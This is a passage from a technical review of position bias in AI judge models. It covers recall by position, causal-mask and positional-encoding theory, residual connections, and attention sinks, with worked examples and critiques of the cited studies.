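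The curve therefore predicts no preference if its two ends are equally strong, and otherwise a preference for the answer nearer the stronger end. To see how large the effect could be, suppose each answer has four merits, the judge scores an answer by the number of merits it notices, and its sensitivity g is 1. If it notices 95% of the merits in both answers, the scores are equal and each answer wins with probability 0.50. If it notices 95% in the first but only 85% in the second, the scores are 3.8 and 3.4, and the first answer wins with probability 0.60.

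Suppose a judge compares three answers, each with four merits worth one point. It notices 95% of the merits in the first and last answers and 85% in the middle one, and each answer's chance of winning is proportional to e raised to its score. The first and last answers then each win 37% of the time and the middle one 25%. If the answers have four faults instead, each subtracting a point, the middle answer wins 43% of the time because the judge misses more of its faults. The middle answer should therefore win less often than the others when all three are good, which is the usual case in a comparison of competent models, though some experiments with three-way choices have found a preference for the middle option.

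In a prompt with two answers, the middle tokens fall roughly where the first answer ends and the second begins. If recall is weakest there, the judge has the most trouble recalling the end of the first answer and the start of the second. Many answers put their main point first, so this could slightly favor the first answer. This is a conjecture, and it assumes that recall varies smoothly with position over a few hundred tokens.

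The text between the answers and the verdict could matter as well. In GPT-J, the recency effect disappeared when ten further facts about the same people followed the list. A judge that explains itself before giving a verdict similarly adds statements about the same two answers. If recall explains the bias, the judge should favor the second answer less when it explains itself first than when it replies at once. The studies in the previous section fit this loosely. Zheng and colleagues' judges wrote explanations and favored the first answer, while Zhang and colleagues' judges replied with a single letter and favored the second. But the judges, texts and years were all different, and in another experiment a model that chose at once favored the first text.

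That experiment is the closest test of two short texts among these studies. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google, two short documents that recommended different things, such as Agile and Waterfall for running a project, and had it choose one of the two words. Fitch used 13 pairs of words and ran each pair in four versions, so that each word appeared equally often in each position and under each source label. This cancels any general bias toward a word.

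The model favored the first document in all ten versions, which differed only in the wording around the disagreement between the documents. In the earlier formula, b ranged from 0.17 to 0.88, so the model would pick the first document 54% to 71% of the time if nothing else affected its choice. The bias toward the first document was strongest when the documents were identical except for the recommended word. This resembles the deeper curve that Mamba showed for facts with the same verb, although that experiment measured recall and this one measured choice.

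This preference for the first text seems unlikely to be a failure of recall, because the documents were tiny and each recommended a single word. Fitch also tested whether the model was copying after a repeated phrase like "is Agile", the sort of pattern an induction head picks up. Removing the phrase did not weaken the preference, and with neutral headings it made the preference stronger. When position competed with labels such as "official guideline" or "team update", the labels had about four times as much influence. These results come from one small model and 13 pairs of words, and choosing between two recommendations is not the same as judging the quality of two answers, but they do show that a preference for the first text can arise when recall is easy.

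Larger leans, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's on news summaries, are even harder to explain by recall. If recall were the cause, the judge would have to miss enough of the first summary's merits to outweigh the real difference in quality in nine pairs out of ten. The summaries are short, and the recall experiments give no reason to expect such a large loss.

### Recall and judging in the same model families

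If recall determined the direction of a judge's position bias, a model that recalls early text better should favor the first of two good answers, and a model that recalls late text better should favor the second. None of the studies described so far measured both recall and position bias in the same model. The closest comparison is between related models from different studies.

| Family | Recall by position | Lean as a judge |
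|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Better at both ends (Liu and colleagues) | First in 2023 (Zheng and colleagues), slightly second in 2024 (Shi and colleagues) |
| GPT-4 | Similar to the other models, on fewer tests (Liu and colleagues) | First in 2023 (Zheng and colleagues), almost none on MT-Bench in 2024 (Shi and colleagues) |
| Claude 1 | Better at both ends for passages, nearly perfect for codes (Liu and colleagues) | First, or second after the assistants' names changed (Zheng and colleagues) |
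| Mistral | Better for late tokens, in Mistral-7B (Bajaj and colleagues) | Second story rated higher, in Mistral Large 3 (@LechMazur) |

Mistral is the only family in the table where the two directions match, but the match means little because the models differ greatly in size and age, and one test used random tokens while the other used short stories. For the two GPT families and Claude 1, recall is strong at both ends of the text, which does not predict a direction unless one end is clearly stronger. Recall also would not explain Claude-v1's reversal, since the answers stayed in the same positions when the assistants' names changed.

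Models in the same family may differ in whether they recall early or late text better. Menschikov and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B did best with early passages. In a second experiment by Bajaj and colleagues, the next version, Llama-3.1-8B, retrieved late items more strongly than early ones. That prompt was about as long as a typical judge's, with five short items separated by 200 random tokens each. The difference might come from the tasks or from the model versions, but either way, inferring one model's recall pattern from another in its family could be misleading.

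The recency effect in recall grew with input length until the window was about half full, so a judge driven by recall should lean more toward the second answer in longer prompts. Shi and colleagues' data showed no such relation, although their prompts may have filled too little of the window for the effect to appear.

A better test would measure recall and verdicts with the same judge on the same pairs. Researchers could plant the same small error in the first or the second answer, ask the judge to report any errors, and separately ask for its verdict in both orders. If recall drives position bias, judges that miss more errors in one position should favor good answers in that position less often, and the bias should shrink on pairs where the judge reports everything correctly. If a judge finds errors equally well in both positions and still favors one, its bias would have some other cause.

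## How the causal mask and positional encodings weight early and late text

A judge can recall both answers perfectly and still draw more on one of them when it writes its verdict. The transformer's causal mask and positional encoding could each cause this. Both work the same way on every text, so a calculation can show which answer they favor, if either.

Later theory builds on a calculation by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, of where the information in a token comes from after several layers of attention. After one layer, the attention weights give the answer directly. In the second layer, a token attends to tokens that have already taken in information from others, so information can also reach it indirectly. The influence of an input token on a later token is the share of the later token's information that comes from the input token,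 either directly or through other tokens.

### Routes through the layers

Wu and colleagues treat the mask as a directed graph in which each token is a point and an arrow runs from token j to token i if i may attend to j. Under the causal mask, arrows run from each token to itself and to every later token. Each layer carries information along one arrow, so a three-layer network carries it along every chain of three arrows.

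A simple model of a judge's prompt has four tokens: the question, the first answer, the second answer, and the place where the judge writes its verdict. With two layers, the question can reach the verdict by four routes. It can pass through the first answer, pass through the second, or go straight to the verdict in either layer and stay in place during the other. The first answer has three routes and the second answer has two. With three layers, the numbers are ten, six and three.

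The weight of a route is the product of the attention weights along its arrows, and a block's influence is the sum over all its routes. This is the same arithmetic as matrix multiplication. If A(t) is the table of attention weights in layer t, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it attends to, then the influences after T layers are

P = A(T) × … × A(2) × A(1)

The verdict's row of P lists the influence of each block on the verdict, and its entries add up to one.

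If every block attends equally to everything it can see, the question attends only to itself, the first answer gives ½ to the question and ½ to itself, the second answer gives ⅓ to each of three blocks, and the verdict gives ¼ to each of four. After one layer, each answer's influence on the verdict is 0.25. After two layers, the first answer's three routes add up to ½ × ¼ + ⅓ × ¼ + ¼ × ¼, or 0.27, and the second answer's two routes add up to ⅓ × ¼ + ¼ × ¼, or 0.15. After three layers, the first answer's influence is 0.20 and the second's is 0.06.

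Earlier blocks gain influence because they have more routes to the verdict and because the blocks just after them divide their attention among fewer candidates, giving each more weight. Most of the gain goes to the question, whose influence rises with depth from 0.25 to 0.52 and then to 0.72. The first answer's influence shrinks with depth, but its lead over the second answer widens.

Wu and colleagues prove that this drift continues without limit. As layers are added, the first token's influence on every token approaches one, and after t + 1 layers the influence of any later token j is at most

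C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C is a constant below one and ε is a lower limit on the attention weights. The proof does not depend on what the text is about. It requires only that the matrices that produce the attention scores, and those that carry information from layer to layer, stay within bounds. The formula that turns scores into weights never yields exactly zero, so no layer can remove an arrow, and the first token is the only one with a route to every other token. If each token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, the drift is slower but ends in the same place.

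Taken literally, the theorem implies that a deep enough network of this kind would base its verdict on the instructions and ignore both answers, because the first token of a judge's prompt belongs to the instructions. Any lead the first answer has over the second would occur in shallower networks, where the theorem only sets upper limits on each answer's influence and doesn't establish which is larger.

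Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, point out that a token's attention weights set only how much it takes directly from an earlier token, not how much reaches it through the tokens in between. In the two-layer example, the verdict attends equally to both answers, but the first has nearly twice the influence of the second. Almost a third of the first answer's influence comes through the second answer.

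The four-block example ignores content, so an answer full of errors gets the same weight as a good one. It has no feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention, and no residual connections, which add a layer's output to what the token already held. The theorem allows attention to depend on content, but it also leaves out feed-forward layers and residual connections.

### How distance penalties and RoPE change the weights

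ALiBi subtracts a penalty of m × (i − j) from each attention score before the scores become weights, where i − j is the distance between the tokens and m is a fixed slope. A token's weight therefore falls by a factor of e^(−m) with each step back, so a slope of about 0.69 halves the weight at each step. With that slope and the four blocks, the verdict's attention weights are 0.53 on itself, 0.27 on the second answer, 0.13 on the first and 0.07 on the question.

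| Attention | Layers | Question | First answer | Second answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Equal | 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Equal | 3 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Halving with each step | 1 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Halving with each step | 2 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Halving with each step | 3 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

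With halving, the second answer has more influence after one or two layers, but the first has more after three, even though the mask and penalty stay the same.

Wu and colleagues derive a general formula for this competition. Up to constant factors, the influence of a token d steps back after t + 1 layers is

(number of routes) × e^(−md), where the number of routes is (t + d)! / (t! d!)

As distance grows, the number of routes increases and the penalty factor shrinks, so influence peaks at a distance of about t / (e^m − 1), where t is the number of layers and m is the slope of the penalty. A steeper slope moves the peak toward the end of the text, and more layers move it toward the beginning.

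As a rough example, suppose a judge has 32 layers, each answer is 300 tokens long, and the verdict directly follows the second answer. With a slope of 0.8, which Wu and colleagues used in their experiments, the formula puts the peak about 25 tokens back, near the end of the second answer. A slope of 0.07 puts it about 430 tokens back, inside the first answer, and a slope of 0.05 puts it just over 600 tokens back, in the question. The prediction is sensitive to the slope, but these figures are poor forecasts for any real judge because the constant factors can be large in a deep network, content can shift influence within those factors, and real ALiBi models use a different slope for each attention head.

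RoPE, the more common encoding, has no explicit distance penalty. An attention score is the dot product of two lists of numbers, a query from the token that attends and a key from the token it attends to. RoPE splits each list into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the difference between the query and key angles affects the score, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. If the query and key arrows pointed in nearly the same direction before the turn, the score falls as the distance grows.

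The pairs turn at different speeds. Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models rely mostly on the slow pairs, so they analyze the slowest, which turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. They find that attention weights then fall roughly as e^(−c × d² × θ²), where d is the distance in tokens, θ is that angle and c is a constant. If c is about 1, a token loses less than 0.1% of its weight at 300 tokens back and less than 0.4% at 600, a negligible difference between two answers of ordinary length. The mask's pull toward early text would then dominate in a model with RoPE, unless the model relies on faster pairs or has learned to attend differently.

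### What small trained networks did

Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small networks of single-head attention layers followed by a classifier. Each sequence contained eight items, each followed by its label, and ended with a query from the same class as at least one of the items. The network had to produce the matching label. The test items came from classes absent from the training data, so the network had to find the label in the sequence rather than rely on memory.

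The test resembled a swap test. In each pair of sequences, two positions held identical items and only the position with the right label differed, so any gap in accuracy between the sequences had to come from position. The researchers compared the first, middle and last positions this way, with 10,000 sequences in each test set, and averaged the results over five runs.

The networks were first trained on data where the correct item was equally likely to be in any position. Adding layers increased the bias toward early positions, both with every positional encoding tested and without one. The distance penalty and RoPE both weakened that bias and shifted some of it toward recent items, but the penalty had a much stronger effect. These results agree with the theory.

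The gaps involving the first position were notably larger than the gap between the middle and the last. In a judge's prompt, both answers come after the instructions and usually after the question, so the comparison between middle and last is the closer match. The early bias that these networks developed without help from the data may therefore be too weak at the answers' positions to explain a judge's preference for the first answer.

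In a second experiment, the researchers trained two-layer networks on sequences where the correct item was always first or last, with equal probability. Networks with RoPE or with sinusoidal encoding, an older method that adds a position signal to each token, learned to favor both ends and did worst in the middle. Networks with a causal mask and no encoding learned to favor only the start. When the training data favored only the first, only the middle or only the last position, the networks with an encoding learned that bias. The U-shaped curve appeared only with data that favored both ends.

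A causal transformer with RoPE can learn a bias toward any position. The mask makes an early bias easier to learn, because an early bias needs no position signal, but it does not prevent a late one. This is consistent with the differences between judges, since some strongly favor the second answer although presumably all of them have a causal mask. It also makes the mask a weaker explanation for the direction of a judge's bias, because training can override the mask's effect so easily that the mask predicts little about a model that has been through several kinds of training.

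In MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, the study's first author, Xinyi Wu, warns that these biases can be "extremely harmful" in tasks such as ranking. The concern is reasonable, but the networks in the study retrieved labels and did not compare the quality of two texts. The article also lists training data as a cause of position bias, and Wu recommends extra training for models whose data had a known bias.

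### Residual connections keep later text in play

A limit in which only the first token matters does not describe the language models people use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, gives an exact formula that shows how far off it is. With equal attention and no residual connections, the influence of text at a fraction x of the way through a long prompt is, after H layers, proportional to

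(ln(1/x))^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

With one layer, every position in the prompt has the same influence on the last token. With more layers, influence is high near the start of the prompt (x = 0) and falls to zero at the end (x = 1). If a prompt has a question and two answers of the same length, then after 24 layers the two answers together have less than 10⁻¹⁸ of the influence on the last token, so such a model could not judge them.

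Residual connections prevent this. Each layer adds to a token's existing list of numbers instead of replacing it, so part of the token's own information passes through every layer unchanged. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes this as a token reinforcing itself after every round of mixing, which slows the mixing. In Chowdhury's model, each layer keeps a share 1 − α of the token's existing numbers and takes a share α from attention.

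With α = ½, equal attention and three layers, the influences in the four-block example become 0.38 for the question, 0.22 for the first answer, 0.16 for the second and 0.24 for the verdict. The profile is now U-shaped, but the question and the verdict are at its ends, the answers are in the middle, and the second answer has the least influence of all. A U-shaped curve over the whole prompt therefore does not imply that either answer benefits from being at an end.

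The outcome changes again if attention halves with each step of distance. With residual connections, the first answer has a weight of 0.17 after three layers and the second has 0.24. Without them, the first answer was ahead by 0.28 to 0.24. With residual connections, the second answer stays ahead through five layers, and the first takes the lead at the sixth. A researcher who knew only that a judge has a causal mask and a distance penalty could not tell which answer the architecture favors.

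Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove the general tendencies behind these numbers. If later tokens direct their attention, on the whole, no earlier in the text than the tokens before them do, additional layers move influence toward the start. Stronger residual connections and encodings that favor recent tokens move it toward the end. The condition on attention held almost exactly in the averaged attention of the trained models they examined.

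They then compared predictions with measurements in ten open models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Five used ALiBi, and five used RoPE or a mix of RoPE and no encoding. For each model, they measured how sensitive the probability of the predicted next word was to each token in a 256-token passage, averaged over 1,000 passages. They repeated the comparison with other text collections, for 30 combinations of model and collection in all.

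The researchers scored each prediction by how far the predicted influence would have to move, on average, to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the passage's length. The measured profiles were broad and often U-shaped. The theory without residual connections puts nearly all influence on the first token, so it was off by 0.62. A version that gives attention and the residual connection equal weight in every layer was off by 0.60. When the researchers instead used the balance they measured in each layer, the error fell to 0.09.

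The result is most striking for the ALiBi models. The researchers removed all content from the predicted attention, keeping only the mask and the slopes, and the predictions were still off by no more than 0.15 on the main text collection. The architecture therefore predicts much of where influence falls in these models, averaged over many texts. For RoPE, removing the content would also have removed the position signal, so the predictions used attention averaged over real text.

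Chowdhury objects that the balance between attention and residual connections came from trained models, so the predictions cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training. He first tests an untrained network, the 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with random weights. In texts of 2,048 tokens, early and late tokens already influenced the last token more than middle tokens did, as his formula predicts. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, because the queries and keys of an untrained network point in random directions and remain random after RoPE rotates them. Any preference that RoPE creates for near or distant text must therefore come from the weights a model learns.

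After training, the same model's profile kept its U shape but gained sharp spikes. Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators and found spikes where one excerpt ended and the next began. A judge's prompt has similar boundaries at the start of each answer. If other models behave the same way, the opening of each answer would have extra influence, but this gives no reason to favor one opening over the other. The result comes from a single small model, and Chowdhury notes that measuring sensitivity does not test recall.

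None of these studies measured an AI judge's verdicts. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and performance to later work, and the link between influence and preference is even less direct. Greater influence for the first answer would help it if both answers are good and hurt it if both are bad, as better recall would.

### The claim that primacy is unavoidable

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue the much stronger claim that the causal mask makes primacy mathematically inevitable, and that position bias in model judges is therefore "a fundamental architectural property" that training cannot remove. The first author is Jikun Wu, not the Xinyi Wu of the 2025 study.

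Their argument starts with what they call positional privilege, which is the total attention that a position receives from itself and all later positions, summed over the layers:

Φ(j) = Σ over layers, Σ over i ≥ j, of the expected attention weight of j for i

Under equal attention, Φ(j) = L × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n), where L is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. In the four-block example, the question receives 2.08 per layer, the first answer 1.08, the second answer 0.58 and the verdict 0.25. The first answer receives more total attention than the second, but the extra comes entirely from its own tokens and the second answer's. The verdict attends equally to both answers, at 0.25 each.

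According to their Lemma 1, privilege always falls from one position to the next. In the proof, they subtract the privilege of a later position k from that of an earlier position j and keep only the attention that j receives from the tokens before k. This step is valid only if the tokens from k onward attend equally to both positions, which the assumptions do not guarantee. As a counterexample, suppose that in one layer the first answer gives 0.5 of its attention to itself, the second answer gives 0.8 to itself and 0.1 to the first, and the verdict gives 0.6 to the second and 0.1 to the first. This layer obeys the causal mask, but the first answer's privilege is 0.7 and the second's is 1.4.

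The researchers then conclude in Theorem 1 that primacy bias is unavoidable. They claim that for any model that meets their assumptions, some reordering of some input changes the probability of some output. Their proof reverses the order of all the input tokens. If no reversal ever changed the output, the output would depend only on which tokens were present. That would contradict their third assumption, that the output depends on both the content and the position of tokens.

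The theorem follows almost entirely from its third assumption. A model whose output depends on position will, almost by definition, respond to some change of order, with or without a causal mask. Any language model that can tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" satisfies the theorem, and that ability is desirable. The theorem also concerns reversals of single tokens, so it doesn't rule out a judge whose verdict stays the same when two intact answers are swapped.

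The word "primacy" adds to the confusion because Wu, Guo and Yiu's definition ignores the direction of the bias. They say a model has a primacy bias of size ε if reversing the input changes the probability of some output by at least ε on average, in absolute terms. By this definition, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which strongly prefers the second of two answers, would have a primacy bias. Their proof supports the claim that order affects the output, but the effect could be too small to notice, since the proof requires only a difference greater than zero.

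The researchers also derive that the bias grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but they do so by comparing the first token with the last. When the question and both answers are equally long, the middle of the first answer is halfway through the prompt and the middle of the second is five sixths of the way through. Under equal attention, this gives a gap in privilege of about 0.51 per layer, whether the answers are 300 or 3,000 tokens long. Even if the lemma held, it would not imply a stronger bias in longer prompts.

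*Bias by Necessity* tests 12 models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate toward it. Each model read eight sentences of background text, one of which contained a number that was clearly too high or too low, and then estimated a quantity such as the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica. The models for which the paper gives figures showed anchoring rates between 38% and 51%, and a curve that declines exponentially as the number appears later explained 89% of the variation in the effect. In two experiments with 464 people, an anchor had a stronger effect when it came before the background information than when it came after, and a memory task widened that difference.

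This is some evidence that early text can have a lasting effect on a model's output. But the anchoring experiments measure how a number distorts an estimate, whereas a judge has to read and compare two answers that are both relevant to its task. The experiments have no second, competing anchor, so they cannot show which of two would have had more effect. They also average over models with different encodings, and Wu, Guo and Yiu describe the fitted rate of decline as an estimate for the group rather than for any particular encoding.

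Their last theorem concerns the computation needed to remove the bias. Averaging a model's output over all n! orders of n items makes the output the same for every order, but this quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Another way is to drop the causal mask, and T5, whose encoder has none, showed no primacy in recall. For long lists, the researchers suggest averaging over a sample of the orders, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. A pairwise judge compares two answers, which have only two possible orders, so the exact average requires one additional verdict.

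## Attention sinks and where a judge's attention goes

A trained transformer often gives one token, usually the first in the prompt, far more attention than its meaning justifies. This token is called an attention sink. Sinks seem like a simple explanation for judges that favor the first answer, since a large share of attention goes to the start of the text. The influence of early tokens also builds up through the layers, but that is a separate effect and doesn't require a sink.

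### Why sinks form

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found the effect while looking for a way to run models on endless text. The obvious way to save memory is to let the model attend only to the most recent tokens. They tested this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the next token less well. Keeping the latest 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 5,158, while keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 gave 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the model needed some tokens at the start but hardly needed their content.

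Their explanation starts from softmax, the formula that makes attention weights add up to one. Even when no token is useful to a head, its attention weight has to go somewhere. Training most easily settles on the first token because every later token can see it.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if its average attention weight on the first token was above 0.3. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads passed this test on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. They then trained small models, of about 60 million parameters, and varied one thing at a time. The sink appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps and disappeared when they cut the training data sharply. It formed with every positional encoding they tried and with none. When they randomized the first two tokens of every training text, the sink moved from the first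 token to the second.

They also showed that a sink need not supply any information. Each token has a key and a value, and the value is the information it passes on. When the researchers gave every head an extra slot with a learned key and a value fixed at zero, about 73% of heads had their sink on that slot, and none had it on the first token. They also trained billion-parameter models with a kind of attention whose weights need not add up to one. The share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, and the models predicted text almost as well as those with ordinary attention.

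Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax heads need a sink for some tasks. In the task studied, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token and zero everywhere else. To output zero, a head can put its weight on a token that contributes nothing to the output, or it can shrink the values of all the ordinary tokens to zero, which destroys the content it needs at the trigger. A single-layer model with almost no error must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. Attention whose weights don't have to sum to one can solve the task without a sink.

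Ran-Milo cites two heads in real models that work this way. One in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama-2-7B is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia text.

There is less agreement about how a model builds its sink, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) sorts the explanations into four main groups. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, the values representing the first token become much larger at the same layer where the sink appears. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) attributes the first token's special status to the causal mask. Each later token averages over the tokens before it, which evens out its values, but the first token has nothing to average with, so it stands out even before training. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) rejects rotary encoding as the cause,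 which fits Gu and colleagues' results. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) tied the sink in that model to three components, and disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved it. It concludes that no single mechanism produces sinks in all models.

### What a sink on the first token can do to a verdict

The first token of a judge's prompt belongs to the instructions, which are the same in both answer orders. This token can attend only to itself, so its activations in every layer are the same whatever text follows. An attention sink on that token therefore holds no information about either answer or about which came first.

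It also takes weight from both answers in the same proportion. For one head and one attending token i, the softmax formula gives

weight of a token in the first answer / weight of a token in the second = exp(s(i, first) − s(i, second))

and the sink's score does not appear. If a head would split its weight 60 to 40 between the answers and a sink then takes 90% of the total, the answers get 6% and 4%.

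Sinks also vary too little to explain why judges differ. Gu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changed the share of heads with a sink only from 92.5% to 92.9% in Llama-2-7B. Judges, however, range from strongly favoring the first answer to strongly favoring the second. Claude-v1's preference reversed when Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, but the names come later in the prompt, so changing them has no effect at the first token, where sinks usually form.

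A sink could still make an existing bias matter more. By taking attention weight from the answers, it might lower the judge's sensitivity to quality, g, while a preference for the letter A stayed the same. The threshold, b/g, would then rise, so position would outweigh larger quality gaps. *ZeroTuning* (2025) reports that changing the size of the sink by adjusting attention to the first token consistently affected models' behavior across tasks. But a model learns with its sink in place, so its other parts may already compensate for the lost weight.

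Over several layers, a sink also changes how much each answer influences the verdict. In the four-block example, suppose the question block contains the sink and gets ten times the weight of any other block. After two layers without residual connections, the first answer has 1.6 times the second's influence on the verdict, compared with 1.9 times under equal attention. The sink weakens the routes through which the first answer gained its lead, so in this simple model it works slightly against a preference for the first answer.

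Qiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering the Role of Initial Saliency in U-Shaped Attention Bias* that tokens with a higher attention weight relative to the first token tend to receive more attention when the model predicts the next token. They call this initial saliency and present it as a cause of U-shaped attention in addition to positional encoding. Rescaling the weights between the first token and the others improved results on a multi-document question-answering test by up to 3.6%.

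If initial saliency means that a token's own weight on the first token matters, it could favor the first answer. Suppose the first token counts for as much as 100 ordinary tokens, and a 900-token prompt ends with two answers of 300 tokens each. A token in the middle of the first answer then puts 18% of its attention on the first token, and one in the middle of the second answer puts 12%, because its attention is spread over more tokens. These percentages depend on an assumed score for the first token. Qiang and colleagues worked on long texts, and a positional encoding that favors recent tokens could cancel the difference.

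### Smaller sinks between the answers

Some sinks appear later in the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) covers 11 model families and describes sinks that are weaker than the main one. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network create them while the main sink weakens. Gu and colleagues mention earlier reports of sinks on periods and line breaks, at no fixed position. A judge's prompt contains many of both, as well as a label for each answer.

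Unlike the first token of the prompt, a line break after the first answer can attend to that whole answer and hold information about it. Whether this matters depends on what the sink passes on. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink that look the same in a map of attention weights. A head may attend to a token that adds nothing, or to one whose value it passes to many other tokens. A sink of the second kind after the first answer could pass a summary of that answer to every token of the second answer, and to the verdict. The study examined transformers that process images, and none of this work looked for such a sink in a judge's prompt.

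Some evidence suggests that the opening token of each answer does not become a sink just by starting a new block. Gu and colleagues trained models in which each token could attend only to a limited window of preceding tokens. A sink formed on the first token of the whole text, but typically not on the first token in each window.

### Attention to whole items

A judge might give one answer more attention as a whole, even without a sink. *Found in the Middle* (2024) measured the average attention from the last token of a prompt to each document in a list. Attention was higher for documents near the start and end of the list than for those in the middle. This U-shaped pattern survived random shuffling of the documents, so it did not depend on their content. The model's responses also strongly favored the first document, regardless of where the useful one was.

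*Attention Basin* (Yi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; presented at ACL 2026) found the same pattern in ten open models of up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers put the question after the documents and measured attention from the question to each document. The first and last documents got the most. The pattern vanished when the researchers removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]". They conclude that the models recognize the documents as a set and favor the first and last ones.

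Another possible explanation is that the pattern depended on the punctuation itself, since removing it also removes tokens on which smaller sinks can form. Either way, formatting seems to matter more than distance, which would fit the effect of names on Claude-v1. Like the U-shaped recall curve, the basin doesn't predict which of two answers a judge will favor unless one edge is stronger.

Yi and colleagues also tested whether attention predicts performance. They gave the models questions with two useful documents and one irrelevant one, in all six orders. The models answered more accurately in the orders where the useful documents received the most attention, and sometimes did better than when the irrelevant document was left out. But reordering the documents changes everything that depends on position, not just attention.

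Their practical method has the same limit. It measures a model's attention to each position once, in the shallowest layer, and then puts the most relevant document where attention is highest. With five documents per question, average accuracy across the ten models rose from 42.6% in random order to 44.7% on one dataset, and from 32.8% to 34.7% on another. Putting the most relevant document last, without measuring attention, reached 43.6% and 34.5%, which is nearly all of the gain on the second dataset.

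Yi and colleagues offer a proof that more attention to the right document raises the probability of the right answer. The proof assumes that the documents' representations have nothing in common, which poorly describes two answers to the same question. It also assumes that one document is correct and the others are distractions, but a judge has to weigh both answers.

Attention depends on both content and position, and the two effects are hard to separate. Attention sorting, a method from 2023, measures how much attention each document gets, moves the documents with the most attention to the end, and repeats. In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the repetition is needed only because position distorts the first measurement. They estimated the distortion from the documents that got little attention, which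 are mostly irrelevant, and removed it before sorting once. Each prompt had about 28,000 tokens and one document that contained the answer.

| Sorting | Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One pass | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One pass, corrected for position | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five passes | 95.5% | 70.7% |

For the first model, the correction changed nothing. One uncorrected pass already moved the useful document almost to the end, so raw attention identified it well despite any position effect. The second model strongly favored late text, and the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one pass and five, even though its settings were chosen on the same data as the results, which should have made it look better. Both models are old, and an automated research system designed and ran the study and wrote most of the paper. Still, the result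 suggests that attention in a strongly biased model has problems beyond a fixed position bias that can be subtracted.

### Attention to the two answers in a judge

The closest measurement on actual judges comes from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of judges' preference for their own answers. The study used Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version both to write answers and to judge them. For each layer, it computed the average attention per token that each judge gave to each model's answers.

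Both judges attended more to the Instruct version's answers. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because those answers were better. They also found that each judge attended more to its own answers than the other judge did, which they think partly explains self-preference.

The verdicts fit this explanation poorly. The researchers measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the rate from three reference judges. In the comparison between the base model and its Instruct version, self-preference was 25.6 percentage points for the base model and only 0.2 for the Instruct version. Yet the base model attended less to its own answers than to its rival's, while the Instruct version attended more to its own. Differences in attention between judges can still be related to differences in their preferences, but we can't tell which answer a judge overrates from which one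 gets more of its attention.

The study provides little evidence about position because Chen and colleagues averaged the verdicts over both orders to remove position bias and did not separate attention to the answer shown first from attention to the one shown second. A per-token average also hides the effect of length, since an answer twice as long gets twice the total attention at the same average.

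Even attention measurements split by order would not directly measure influence, because a head's output is a sum of values, each multiplied by its attention weight. Suppose the token that produces the verdict puts 0.80 of its weight on a sink, 0.15 on the first answer and 0.05 on the second. If their values have sizes of 0.05, 1 and 3, the contributions are 0.04, 0.15 and 0.15. The sink gets the most attention but contributes the least, and the two answers contribute equally although the first gets three times the weight of the second. Herasimchyk and colleagues point to earlier work showing that raw weights can miss such effects.

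Other methods of tracing an output to the input have problems too. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* tested seven popular ones and found that they consistently assigned noticeable importance to irrelevant text, and that their errors grew as the input got longer.

A correlation between attention and verdicts could also have several causes. More attention may help an answer win, a better answer may attract more attention, or familiar wording may both attract attention and help an answer win. Comparing attention under the two answer orders would show whether the pairs whose attention shifts most after a swap are also the pairs whose verdicts flip. If they aren't, attention is an unlikely cause of the bias. If they are, confirming that attention is the cause would still require changing the attention while keeping the text the same.

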